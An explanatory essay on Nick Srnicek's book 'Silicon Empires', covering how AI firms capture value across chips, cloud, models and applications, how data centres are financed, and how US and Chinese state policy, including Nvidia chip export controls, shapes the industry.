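# Nick Srnicek's Silicon Empires: who captures the value of AI, and with what help from states

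## The book and the analysis of platforms behind it

*Silicon Empires: The Fight for the Future of AI* is a book by Nick Srnicek about who controls artificial intelligence and who profits from it. Srnicek is a political economist who has taught at King's College London since 2017 and is Senior Lecturer in Digital Economy there. He has a doctorate in international relations from the London School of Economics, and his earlier books include *Inventing the Future* (2015, with Alex Williams) and *Platform Capitalism*. Polity published *Silicon Empires* in the UK in October 2025 and in the US in January 2026.

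In a 2026 interview, The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, Srnicek described the book's main argument as a reply to defenders of the large technology companies, who say the size of these firms is no cause for worry because every major technological shift topples the incumbents and lets new companies in. Srnicek thinks this is wrong about AI, because building it requires data, money and compute (the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models), and the incumbents already have all three. OpenAI and Anthropic, the most successful newcomers, depend heavily on the incumbents. His main example is Google. Many people expected chatbots to reduce its revenue from search advertising, which brings in much of its income, but Google put the technology into its own search engine and became one of the three leading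 AI developers.

The book has four chapters, which Toni Čerkez reviews in Radical Philosophy's *AI interregnum* (2026). In the first, Srnicek asks where the value of generative AI lies, and divides the industry into a "stack" of hardware, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. In the second, he distinguishes four strategies for capturing that value, with Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta as the main examples. In the third, "An Interregnum", he argues that the old understanding between Silicon Valley and the US government has broken down, that China's government has brought its own technology firms into line, and that no settled order has replaced the old one. In the last, he compares an American strategy of innovation with a Chinese strategy of diffusion (getting AI into use across many industries), and suggests that diffusion may matter more in the long run.

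Srnicek treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, is useful across most of the economy and improves as it spreads. Ben Wray explains in Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026) that such technologies have usually made money late, once somebody has turned them into products for particular industries. States have therefore often paid for the early work, as they did with the internet and semiconductors. But private companies are leading the work on AI, and they need a return.

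### Platforms and the long downturn

Much of the reasoning in *Silicon Empires* goes back to *Platform Capitalism* (Srnicek, 2017), which first came out in late 2016. In that book, Srnicek set out to explain the big technology companies as ordinary capitalist firms that must find profits to fend off competition, and he left aside their culture and political ambitions.

Srnicek's story starts with manufacturing. American factories dominated world markets after the Second World War, which had devastated their nearest competitors. By the mid-1960s Japanese and German firms were underselling them, and several countries were together able to produce more than the world market demanded. This put pressure on prices, and profits fell, first in the United States and then, through changes in exchange rates, in Japan and Germany. Srnicek takes this account largely from Robert Brenner, a historian of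 capitalism. Manufacturers responded by making production leaner and attacking trade unions. But new competitors kept arriving, from South Korea and Taiwan to China, and growth in the rich economies has trended downwards since the 1970s.

Platforms were funded partly by capital that could not earn much in manufacturing and went elsewhere. In the late 1990s it went into the internet. At the peak of that boom, venture capital investment in technology companies came to nearly 1 per cent of US GDP, and the spending left behind a network of cables and servers that later companies could use. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks cut interest rates close to zero, and investors who wanted better returns turned to riskier assets, including unproven and unprofitable technology companies. This money helped to fund the platforms, which offered a new raw material, data, in return.

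That raw material is data, by which Srnicek means records that something happened, as distinct from knowledge of why it happened. He compares it to oil, with users' activity as the deposit. A firm has to extract the data, store it and refine it before it is worth much. Older businesses were bad at this. A manufacturer, for example, learned almost nothing about what buyers did with a product after it was sold. Srnicek defines a platform as digital infrastructure that enables two or more groups to interact. Its owner is very well placed to record what the groups do, because it acts as their intermediary and also provides the infrastructure they use.

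Platforms also tend towards monopoly because of network effects. The more people use a platform, the more valuable it becomes to everyone else on it, so people join the social network where their friends already are. To start that cycle, platform owners often give one service away and make up the loss on another, as Google does with free email and paid advertising. Owners also set the rules on their platforms. Uber, for example, predicts where demand will rise and puts up prices in advance, though its app may look like a neutral marketplace for rides.

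Google's early history shows how data became a source of revenue. At first the company used its search records only to improve the search engine, which pleased users but earned no money. The dot-com crash made investors less patient, and charging for searches risked driving users away. Google introduced AdWords in October 2000 and later used search data to auction targeted advertising space. By the first quarter of 2016, advertising accounted for 89 per cent of its revenue.

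Srnicek sorts platforms into five types, though one firm can fit several of them and Amazon fits nearly all.

| Type of platform | What the owner does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Analyses data about users and sells advertising space | Google, Facebook |
| Cloud | Rents out the hardware and software that other businesses run on | Amazon Web Services, Salesforce |
| Industrial | Builds the systems that connect factories to the internet | Siemens, GE |
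| Product | Turns a good into a service and charges a subscription or rent | Spotify, Rolls-Royce |
| Lean | Owns as little as possible and profits by cutting costs | Uber, Airbnb |

The cloud platform matters most for AI, because its income is a clear case of rent, meaning money earned beyond what competition would allow by controlling access to something others need. Srnicek (2021), in *Value, rent and platform capitalism*, later built a general account of platforms around this concept, arguing against a popular view on the left that social media users are unpaid workers whose labour the companies exploit. In *Platform Capitalism* he had already objected that messaging a friend is not labour in Marx's sense, since no competitive pressure forces anyone to do it more productively. He added that if billions of users were unpaid workers, this vast new supply of labour should have made capitalism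 as a whole thrive. The world economy was stagnating, so he thought it more likely that advertising platforms were capturing value that other industries produce. That inference is hasty, because growth can be weak for many reasons unrelated to advertising platforms.

Less of this applies to AI than one might expect. Srnicek jokes in the interview with The Blockchain Socialist that the new book is "platform capitalism 2.0, but there's no platforms and far less capitalism". AI companies do not yet have network effects to protect them, and when one releases a better model, users move to it. Data also plays a different role. Social media companies wanted personal data for advertising, while AI developers first wanted whatever text they could scrape from the internet. Everybody now has that text, and the advantage has shifted to specialised data for fields such as coding and mathematics. Since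 users can switch so easily, something other than network effects has to explain why control of AI would become concentrated.

### Compute and skilled labour

Srnicek had offered an explanation more than two years before ChatGPT, in *Data, Compute, Labour* (Srnicek, 2020), a short essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. He criticised a debate that was almost entirely about data. Sceptics said that extra data soon adds little value, since for most purposes a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is hardly worth more than one that is right 94 per cent of the time. Others feared a cycle in which more data makes a better product, a better product attracts more users, and the users supply more data. Srnicek thought both sides were neglecting two much older inputs, fixed capital (the buildings and machines a firm owns) and labour.

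A company with far more compute than its rivals can get a working product to users sooner. Engineers develop a model by repeatedly adjusting settings, testing the result on fresh data and finding faults, and more compute shortens each round. As the world changes and the product becomes outdated, the company can retrain it faster than others can retrain theirs, which keeps it better and draws in more users. Its researchers can also try out ideas at a scale that smaller firms cannot afford. Srnicek quotes an investor who likened a very big computer to a time warp, because its owner can do things now that may not make economic sense for anybody else for another decade.

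In 2020, few people knew how to use machines like these, and those who did commanded salaries that in general only the largest companies could pay. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. Researchers left universities for the money and the compute. Google also gave away TensorFlow, a toolkit for building AI models, and graduate students who learned on it entered the job market already used to Google's way of working.

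The extra users bring in revenue that pays for the next data centre, completing the cycle, although Srnicek leaves this step largely implicit.

The essay's figures are now dated, but they show the scale Srnicek had in mind. He wrote that the compute used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, 300,000-fold growth takes a little over five years, so the figure describes the period up to about 2017. It matches a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, which Srnicek lists among his references. One estimate put the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, at $35 million. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had capital expenditures of $73.5 billion in 2019, a total that covers more than data centres because the companies did not publish that spending separately.

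These numbers show that the leaders were spending heavily, but they don't prove that compute is the barrier to entry, because rich companies may spend heavily on whatever they do. Anthropic is a more telling case. In the 2026 interview, Srnicek describes it as so short of compute that it was limiting how much its customers could use its services. Compute evidently does constrain a company in that position. But Anthropic had also reached the front of the field while relying on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so a company can apparently enter by renting compute. The question is then what the companies supplying that compute get in return.

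The essay also bears on policy, because if hardware and staff matter as much as data, policies that only open up data will do little to reduce the dominance of the largest firms.

### Starting from ownership

All of these works belong to left political economy. Political economists study production and trade together with the power relations around them, and those on the left usually begin with ownership and class. Srnicek looks first at who owns the data centres and the models, then at how the owners earn profit or rent, and finally at which groups of owners ally with which parts of the state. According to the review in Public Seminar (2026), for example, he explains Washington's wavering over chip exports to China by pointing to competing interests within the US technology industry rather than to Donald Trump's temperament.

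States are the main addition since *Platform Capitalism*, where Srnicek deliberately set aside the idea of technology companies as political actors. Čerkez, in Radical Philosophy, notes that *Silicon Empires* turns from markets to geopolitics about halfway through, and that Srnicek himself says a book written ten years earlier would have stopped at the stack. Srnicek still emphasises capital over labour. In 2017 he conceded that some readers would find this crudely economic, but replied that giving capital the leading role only reflected reality because the labour movement was so weak. His purpose is still openly political. He wants to offer "a map of the terrain in which we must fight", as quoted in Jacobin.

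Some of this sounds like technofeudalism, a thesis that the Greek economist and former finance minister Yanis Varoufakis and the French economist Cédric Durand have each developed at book length. They too put rent at the centre, but they think it is carrying the economy out of capitalism. "Profit drives capitalism, rent drove feudalism," Varoufakis said in WIRED's *Welcome to the age of technofeudalism* (2024). In his version, the owners of cloud platforms now stand above ordinary capitalists and exploit them, while users work for the platforms unpaid. Durand is more careful, according to the review essay in American Affairs' *Technofeudalism versus Total Capitalism*, and admits that the parallel with medieval Europe is incomplete. In *Platform Capitalism*, Srnicek argued that firms whose power rests on owning information "remain capitalist", because they face the same imperatives as any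 other company. He wrote that before either book appeared, in response to an earlier claim that a new class had arisen outside capitalism. Developing Economics' *Digital Lords or Capitalist Titans?* (2025) has since drawn on his work to argue, against the technofeudal thesis, that digital rent is a new form of capitalist rent. In ZNetwork's *The Marxist case for the technofeudal hypothesis*, Varoufakis denies that Big Tech's wealth comes chiefly from holding passive assets. He attributes it to gigantic investments in machines by companies as ruthless as Ford once was, a description that fits Srnicek's account at least as well as it fits feudalism.

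## How firms try to profit from AI

How much a company can charge depends largely on how easily its customers can switch to a competitor. In AI, switching is much easier in some of the four layers of Srnicek's stack than in others.

### The four layers

The bottom layer is hardware, meaning chips built for the few kinds of calculation that AI needs in enormous quantities. Nvidia dominates this layer, with up to 92 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the kind of chip it sells, according to the book's figure as reported in Radical Philosophy's review. Nvidia's software, CUDA, strengthens its position because so many developers have built their work on it. Srnicek describes a concerted effort to break this hold. Microsoft, Google and Meta are helping to develop Triton, an open alternative to CUDA, and all the big cloud companies are designing their own chips to escape Nvidia's prices.

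Some firms try to profit by renting out infrastructure. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips wired together in a data centre, so most AI developers rent them through the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 64 per cent of the world market for all cloud computing, not only AI. Smaller "neo-clouds", some of which used to mine bitcoin, survive for now because demand for compute exceeds supply. The shortage is such that Microsoft has had to ration compute among its own staff.

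The model layer has far more firms. In 2023, 96 firms released 182 new foundation models (general models that others can build on), and most were free to download. Only a handful of companies make the best models, though, and customers with difficult work want one of those, so the number of firms is a poor measure of competition. The top layer is applications, such as ChatGPT or Adobe's image tools, and Srnicek considers it the least settled of the four.

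These shares date from before 2026, and Nvidia's probably overstates its control of the AI chip market. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, which a share of the graphics processor market would leave out because they aren't graphics processors. Google doesn't publish how many it uses. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Anthropic is leasing TPUs that draw more than a gigawatt of power, and investors have committed $34.5 billion of debt to pay for them. That is a very large order that didn't go to Nvidia. In the interview with The Blockchain Socialist, Srnicek mentions estimates that Google now has more compute than any other company.

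### Who keeps the value

Companies that supply a general-purpose technology rarely keep much of the value it creates, because most of that value arises later, in the industries that use the technology. An electricity company charges a factory for power, but earns nothing extra if the factory rearranges its machines to make far better use of each unit. Competition also keeps prices down, since companies that sell much the same thing can't charge much more than it costs to provide.

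In an invented example, a law firm uses an application that checks contracts, a service worth 100 a month to the firm. Because rival applications exist, the application maker can charge only 60. It pays a model company to use its model, the model company pays a cloud company for compute, and the cloud company pays for chips. The table shows what each party keeps after paying its supplier, but before its own costs, such as staff and research.

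| | Many rival models | One clear leader | One clear leader, scarce compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Application maker | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Model maker | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| Cloud company | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Chip supplier | 12 | 12 | 20 |

When many models compete, the model company charges 25 and pays the cloud company 20. If it charged more, the application maker would switch to another model. A company whose model is clearly the best can charge 45 and keep 25, at the application maker's expense. But if compute is also scarce, the cloud company can raise its price from 20 to 35, and most of the model company's gain goes to the cloud company and the chip supplier. A model company therefore needs both a lead over its rivals and enough compute on reasonable terms.

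### Four strategies

Srnicek's four strategies are ways of dealing with this problem, and most companies mix them.

Amazon and Microsoft follow an infrastructure strategy. They rent out compute and earn money whichever application succeeds, so they want AI to spread as widely as possible and benefit from cheap models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot comparable with ChatGPT at a much lower cost, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed it, according to Jacobin. Microsoft has also offered American teachers free use of a chatbot through an education non-profit, aiming to tie schools to its servers.

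OpenAI's spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, suggests how well renting computing power to AI companies can work. IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb* (2025) cites Financial Times figures by which OpenAI appears to have spent more than $12.4 billion there over seven quarters just on running its models for users, while its implied revenue was at least $6.8 billion. Microsoft earned cloud revenue whether or not OpenAI made a profit, although as OpenAI's main backer it may have supplied some of the money itself.

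The infrastructure strategy would fail if the cloud companies built far more capacity than their customers wanted. Nvidia could also take much of the rent by charging more for chips. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia economist Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) adds that demand for large data centres could weaken if more computing moved onto phones, vehicles and factory equipment.

OpenAI and Anthropic follow a frontier strategy. They sell subscriptions to individuals and charge businesses to build on their models, but they can charge well only while those models are among the best. Srnicek thinks this helps explain their interest in artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean a model that works in every sector. A company with such a model would not need a separate product for each industry, and much less of the value would go to application makers. But rivals may catch up before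 a model earns back its training cost, and selling products can take attention away from research.

In 2026 the frontier companies' revenue grew much faster than most people expected. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI had passed $25 billion by February. The writer Benjamin Todd put the two companies' combined figure at $100 billion by July in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

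But a company can keep little of its revenue. In the invented example, the model company with many rivals takes in 25 and keeps 5. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have no audited accounts that would show outsiders how much is left after paying for compute. The revenue figures do show that customers will pay a lot for leading models, even though they can easily switch between them.

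Google follows what Srnicek calls a conglomerate strategy. It makes chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells products for particular industries, including tools for health care and drug development. In the invented example, a company that owned all four layers would keep 60 in every column, whichever layer had the upper hand. Huawei is trying something similar in China.

Owning every layer also cuts costs. Srnicek says in the interview that Google can fit its models closely to its own chips, which makes them fast and cheap to run. Anthropic uses a mix of chips, so it cannot tune its models as closely to one kind. Google's weakness is that it has to be good at everything. A specialist could beat it in any one layer, and a hospital or bank may prefer a supplier that knows its business better.

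Meta and Alibaba became the main examples of an open strategy. They gave away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, though the company may keep its training data and methods secret. Meta earned nothing directly from the downloads, and most of its revenue still came from advertising. It hoped that many outside developers would improve the models, and that it could lower its costs by using those improvements in its own systems. Free models also limit what other companies can charge for theirs, which helps a company that makes its money from applications.

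Giving models away makes sense only while the indirect benefits cover the cost of training, and in 2026 both companies changed course. By the time of the interview, Meta had kept its newest model closed, though it reportedly might release it later. Alibaba had also kept the latest of its Qwen models closed, after they had been the most popular open series. Srnicek argues that training costs are rising by orders of magnitude, so giving models away may have been worthwhile for the previous generation but not for this one. He put open models about six months behind closed ones and expected the gap to widen. This strategy has held up worst of the four. Companies may use it while they are behind and give it up once they have a model worth selling.

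### Control without ownership

Srnicek uses "control without ownership" to describe how large companies gain power over start-ups they haven't bought. One way is to fund them. In 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion invested in AI, according to Radical Philosophy. Start-ups need to spend much of their money on compute, so some of it is likely to return to the investors as cloud revenue. New Left Review's *After AI* describes a similar deal, in which Nvidia planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, a major buyer of its chips. Large companies have also hired away a start-up's staff without buying the company, which gives them the staff's knowledge and avoids the scrutiny that a takeover would bring.

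By 2026, suppliers were also guaranteeing some of their customers' payments. Anthropic has grown very fast, but it has no long record of steady income to show lenders. Broadcom, which benefits when more TPUs are in use, has therefore promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of debt if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made similar promises about the rent on five data centres that another company, Fluidstack, will lease for Anthropic. Google also supplies Anthropic with chips, even though the two companies compete in models.

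This gives Google and Broadcom less power than it might seem. Investors lent the remaining $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5 per cent interest instead of the 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI treats that difference as the most the guarantee could be worth, because the guaranteed debt also gets repaid first. On the $24 billion borrowed at 5.75 per cent, the difference is $660 million a year, or between 1 and 2 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. But nobody knows whether investors would have lent the whole amount without a guarantee.

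Anthropic relies heavily on chips and buildings that it doesn't own, but it has several suppliers and has become an important customer for them. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the big cloud companies depend on a fairly small number of model developers and business customers. "Control" seems too strong a word for Anthropic's relationship with its suppliers, although it may fit a small start-up with a single backer.

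### Who pays for the data centres

Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of one 200-megawatt data centre campus at about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for chips and other computing equipment. If American companies built everything they have announced or planned, the total could reach $8.2 trillion by 2032. That would be roughly 2.8 per cent of GDP a year, more than the 2.4 per cent spent on American railways between 1865 and 1890. Even the largest technology companies don't want to pay for all of this themselves. Morgan Stanley expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion these companies need between 2025 and 2028.

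For example, Meta sold 80 per cent of its Hyperion data centre project in Louisiana to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion against Meta's future rent. Meta will rent the site for four years at a time. If it leaves early, the venture will sell the property, and Meta must pay any shortfall between the sale price and a guaranteed minimum. Under current accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet, even though Meta will have to pay one or the other.

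The arrangement will cost Meta more than $5 billion in extra interest over the life of the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is worth the price to Meta, because investors value the company more highly when it looks like a software business with few physical assets. New Left Review says Meta wants protection in case AI doesn't develop as promised. Meta could have both motives. Srnicek tends to start his analysis from ownership, which is harder to do with Hyperion because Meta will be the only user of a data centre that mostly belongs to somebody else.

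### Looking past the bubble

Figures like these lead many people to conclude that AI is a bubble, and Srnicek doesn't rule that out. In the interview he doubts that companies will build all the compute they have promised, and he singles out OpenAI's commitments. But he thinks focusing on the bubble draws attention away from what happens over the longer term. According to Jacobin, he argues that new technologies usually go through a painful early period, and that a crash is very unlikely to bring down the largest firms, because their market position is strong and so much else runs on their infrastructure. Any collapse in funding would probably be short, since an early lead in AI is too valuable for these firms to give up.

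This argument is mainly about who would own the technology after a crash. New Left Review's essay largely agrees on that point and suggests that the leading companies could even benefit from an upheaval. That seems right for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which had large profits before the AI boom, but it is much less certain for OpenAI. A crash that ruined the newcomers would leave the industry more concentrated.

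New Left Review raises the harder problem that AI chips may be almost worthless after five years, whereas railways and fibre-optic cables remained useful long after their investors had lost their money. If investment stopped suddenly, there could be less compute available than there is now. Data centre loans often run for five to seven years without the borrower repaying any principal, on the assumption that somebody will then refinance the whole amount. The debt on Anthropic's TPUs relies less on refinancing, because Anthropic's payments over a five-year lease go towards the principal as well as the interest.

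The essay also quotes a JP Morgan estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10 per cent return on the expected spending. OpenAI and Anthropic together were at less than a sixth of that in July 2026. But Anthropic's revenue had grown fivefold in about five months, so the essay's suggestion that the use of AI at work may be slowing now looks doubtful. Bazilian (2026), in *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet*, wrote at the end of July that the evidence needed to justify the spending was still missing, such as how fully companies use the data centres and how much cash the centres produce.

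Timcke argues that so much money is going into AI because capitalism is short of profitable investments elsewhere. Srnicek gives a similar account of how the platforms got their funding. If Timcke is right, the amount of investment is weak evidence of how profitable AI will be.

### Can the customers afford it?

All four strategies depend on other businesses using AI. Ben Wray argues in Jacobin that Srnicek neglects the financial condition of those businesses. Wray draws on the Marxist economist Michael Roberts, who points to the large number of zombie companies, weak firms that have survived since 2008 only because credit was cheap. Such firms can't invest heavily in AI. On this view, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) will spread through the economy only after a wave of bankruptcies has made room for new companies that are ready to use them.

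The objection is a good one, but it probably overstates the cost of getting started. A company can use AI by paying a monthly subscription, while cloud companies and their lenders fund the data centres. Reorganising the work is the expensive part, and New Left Review notes that firms bear this cost before they see any benefit. Weak firms may not be able to wait that long, but healthier competitors can, and they could then take the weak firms' customers. The clearing-out of weak firms that Roberts expects might therefore happen because of AI rather than before it.

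The revenue figures for 2026 prove that some customers are spending heavily on AI, but not that its use has spread widely, since a few industries could account for most of the money. Srnicek says in the interview that the way programming works changed entirely within a few months, and that he expects the rest of the economy to change more slowly. If Wray and Roberts are right, the infrastructure companies have the most to lose, because they are building for an economy in which nearly every firm uses AI. A frontier company could do well for years by selling to a smaller number of rich customers.

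## How states and technology firms became allies and rivals

Building data centres on this scale takes land, water, electricity and minerals, and companies can't secure all of these without help from governments. American technology firms used to ask less of Washington. They mostly wanted it to leave them alone at home and support them abroad. Srnicek calls this arrangement the Silicon Valley Consensus.

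### The Silicon Valley Consensus

The technology firms and the US government both benefited from their alliance, according to Ben Wray's review of the book. The firms faced little regulation at home, and the government helped keep foreign markets open to them and limit foreign taxes and rules. Their supply chains ran through China, which kept costs low. Their success served the government's larger aim of a world in which goods and data crossed borders freely and the United States led.

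American officials also expected trade to change China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that official policy since Nixon had been to bring China into the American-led order, on the assumption that it would then liberalise at home. The Obama administration still held a warier version of this view in 2016, when it negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that would have let the United States, rather than China, write the region's rules.

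China's rise ended the consensus. Its technology companies became serious competitors to American ones, so open markets no longer favoured Silicon Valley as clearly. Donald Trump pulled out of the trade agreement in January 2017, and his national security strategy that year treated China's economic rise as an immediate military threat. Congress then barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Joe Biden went further, signing a law in 2022 to support chip manufacturing in the United States. A few months later, his administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

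AI gave the companies their own reasons to want a more active state. A friendly government can secure supplies of minerals, remove regulations, grant tax breaks and override local opposition to data centres, and Public Seminar describes the Trump administration as a willing partner in this. Srnicek calls the new outlook techno-nationalism, which treats a lead in technology as a national asset for the state to protect and promote. Trump's July 2025 order on AI exports, reproduced in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), is a clear example, since it aims to "secure our continued technological dominance" by getting other countries to adopt American AI.

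Security policy had turned against China before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the demands of generative AI can't have started the change. But those demands help explain why the companies went along with it.

### The tech-industrial complex and its factions

In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden warned of a "tech-industrial complex", echoing Dwight Eisenhower's 1961 warning about the military and its suppliers. The term refers to an alliance between the largest technology companies and parts of the state, above all the military. The alliance formed quickly. According to Jacobin, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI at the start of 2024, and all four had changed course within a year. Srnicek doesn't think it a coincidence that the companies were also in conflict with their workers at the time, many of whom had resisted military work.

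Wray attributes the change partly to money, since AI is expensive and the military can offer large, long-term funding. His example is the $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract shared by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But the whole contract would cover less than 3 per cent of the $320 billion that Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were spending between them in 2025, by Phenomenal World's figures. Help with electricity, building permits and foreign markets is probably worth more to these companies.

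Military contracts matter far more to smaller companies. Anduril, which makes weapons, displaced Microsoft from a $22 billion programme to supply the military with augmented reality. Palantir sells data analysis and surveillance software to governments, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, has published a 22-point manifesto in which he treats the militarisation of AI as inevitable. In *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Fang describes how even Y Combinator, the start-up investor behind Airbnb and Reddit, turned from consumer apps towards defence in August 2024.

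Srnicek therefore distinguishes Big Tech from a "new tech right". According to Radical Philosophy, he sees Big Tech as fairly orthodox and united in its support for free trade. The tech right is more protectionist because its companies are smaller and benefit more directly from state contracts. Its members range from open eugenicists to libertarians who want to found new states, but they share a hostility to "woke" ideas. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade* also finds the tech right more nationalist than older free-market conservatives.

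The book's reviewers disagree about which faction OpenAI belongs to. Public Seminar puts it with Palantir, among start-ups that want to restrict foreign access to American infrastructure, and puts Nvidia and Amazon on the other side. OpenAI has little in common with a weapons company, but it has a commercial reason to want restrictions. Its frontier strategy depends on keeping a lead, and Chinese developers with fewer chips are less likely to catch up. Nvidia loses a customer whenever the US government blocks a sale. The companies would therefore disagree about restrictions even if all their executives had the same politics.

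### Selling chips to China

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with the Biden administration's export limits. The H20 isn't among the company's best chips, but it is good at inference (running a finished model for users). In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales to China anyway, then allowed them after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president in person. Huang argued that China should depend on American chips rather than learn to do without them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

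After a summit with Xi Jinping, China's president, Trump then said he would allow sales to China of a more powerful chip, the H200. In January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one. The terms included a 25 per cent tariff, which applied because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The official in charge of export controls pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

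This time Beijing held up the trade by withholding approval for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong, as reported in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason.

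In the same week, the US government tightened its rules. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced American chips if they provide significant compute to Chinese-owned companies. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, though Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. This should help American cloud companies compete with local ones.

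The US government eased the H200 rules after Srnicek's book had come out in Britain, so the episode is a reasonable test of his view that rival business interests explain Washington's wavering. Nvidia's part in it fits that view well, since the company wanted open markets and lobbied for months, and the policy then changed in its favor.

The other side of the conflict fits this account less well. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick to protest against H20 sales, while start-ups were not prominent in the dispute. Phenomenal World accordingly places the main division between business leaders and officials who believe in a grand struggle with China. The November rule supports this view. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*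 (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to act. Trade diplomacy also played a part, since the H200 offer followed a summit. Business interests help explain why Washington loosened the controls, but they explain much less about why it tightened them again or why Beijing refused the chips.

### How China redirected its platforms

The Chinese government also left its technology companies largely alone at first, because it wanted them to grow. That changed as tensions with the United States increased. From late 2020 the government fined technology companies under competition law, blocked mergers, and stopped Ant Group, a financial company linked to Alibaba, from selling shares to the public. The sale would have raised $34 billion, a world record. Officials said they were controlling the "disorderly expansion of capital".

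The crackdown hit consumer companies such as the food-delivery firm Meituan and the ride-hailing firm DiDi. At the same time, the government pressed technology companies to contribute to industrial development, and it was willing to destroy a good deal of financial value to do this. The sociologist Ya-Wen Lei calls the broader system "techno-developmental capitalism", and Jiang (2024), in *Book Review*, describes it as a mixture of markets and authoritarian rule.

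Chinese companies still have interests of their own. In 2026 several of the largest internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s while their government was trying to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. But Beijing kept hundreds of thousands more out of the country despite growing demand for compute. Washington has found it much harder to stick to a policy when Nvidia objects.

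### Innovation or diffusion

Srnicek thinks China may come out ahead in the long run even if American companies keep building the best models. He relies on *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why industrial revolutions change which countries are most powerful. Ding argues that spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the economy matters more than dominating the most important new industry and taking the profits, which is a common explanation. Spreading the technology depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power because it was better at spreading machine tools and mass production across many industries.

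A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this could matter for AI. Suppose one country uses excellent AI in a fifth of its economy and raises productivity there by 30 per cent, while another uses slightly worse AI in three fifths of its economy and raises it there by 20 per cent. The third and fourth rows show what happens if the first country's AI improves a great deal while the other's stays the same.

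| | Share of economy using AI | Gain where it is used | Gain for the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in innovation | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Leader in diffusion | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Leader in innovation, after its gain doubles | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| Leader in innovation, after its gain doubles again | 20% | 120% | 24% |

The country that leads in diffusion uses AI in three times as much of its economy as its rival does, so it stays ahead until the rival's AI is more than three times as useful. A threefold difference in quality would be enormous for an ordinary technology.

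AI may not be an ordinary technology, because it can help with the research that improves it. A company with the best model could use it to build a better one sooner, and use that one to build the next. A six-month lag would then matter more and more. If AI became twice as useful every six months, a country six months behind would have AI half as useful as the leader's, and in the example the country behind would still come out ahead. If AI became twice as useful every three months, the same lag would leave that country's AI a quarter as useful, and the leader in innovation would win. This is the best argument for the American strategy, and a reason to restrict chips. In Extrapolate's *AI, Capitalism and the Future of Work*, Srnicek discusses how beliefs about a fast or slow "takeoff" influence export controls.

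Srnicek leans towards the view that AI will spread gradually, as he told The Blockchain Socialist. But slow diffusion would also delay the benefits of China's strategy and give an American lead more time to compound.

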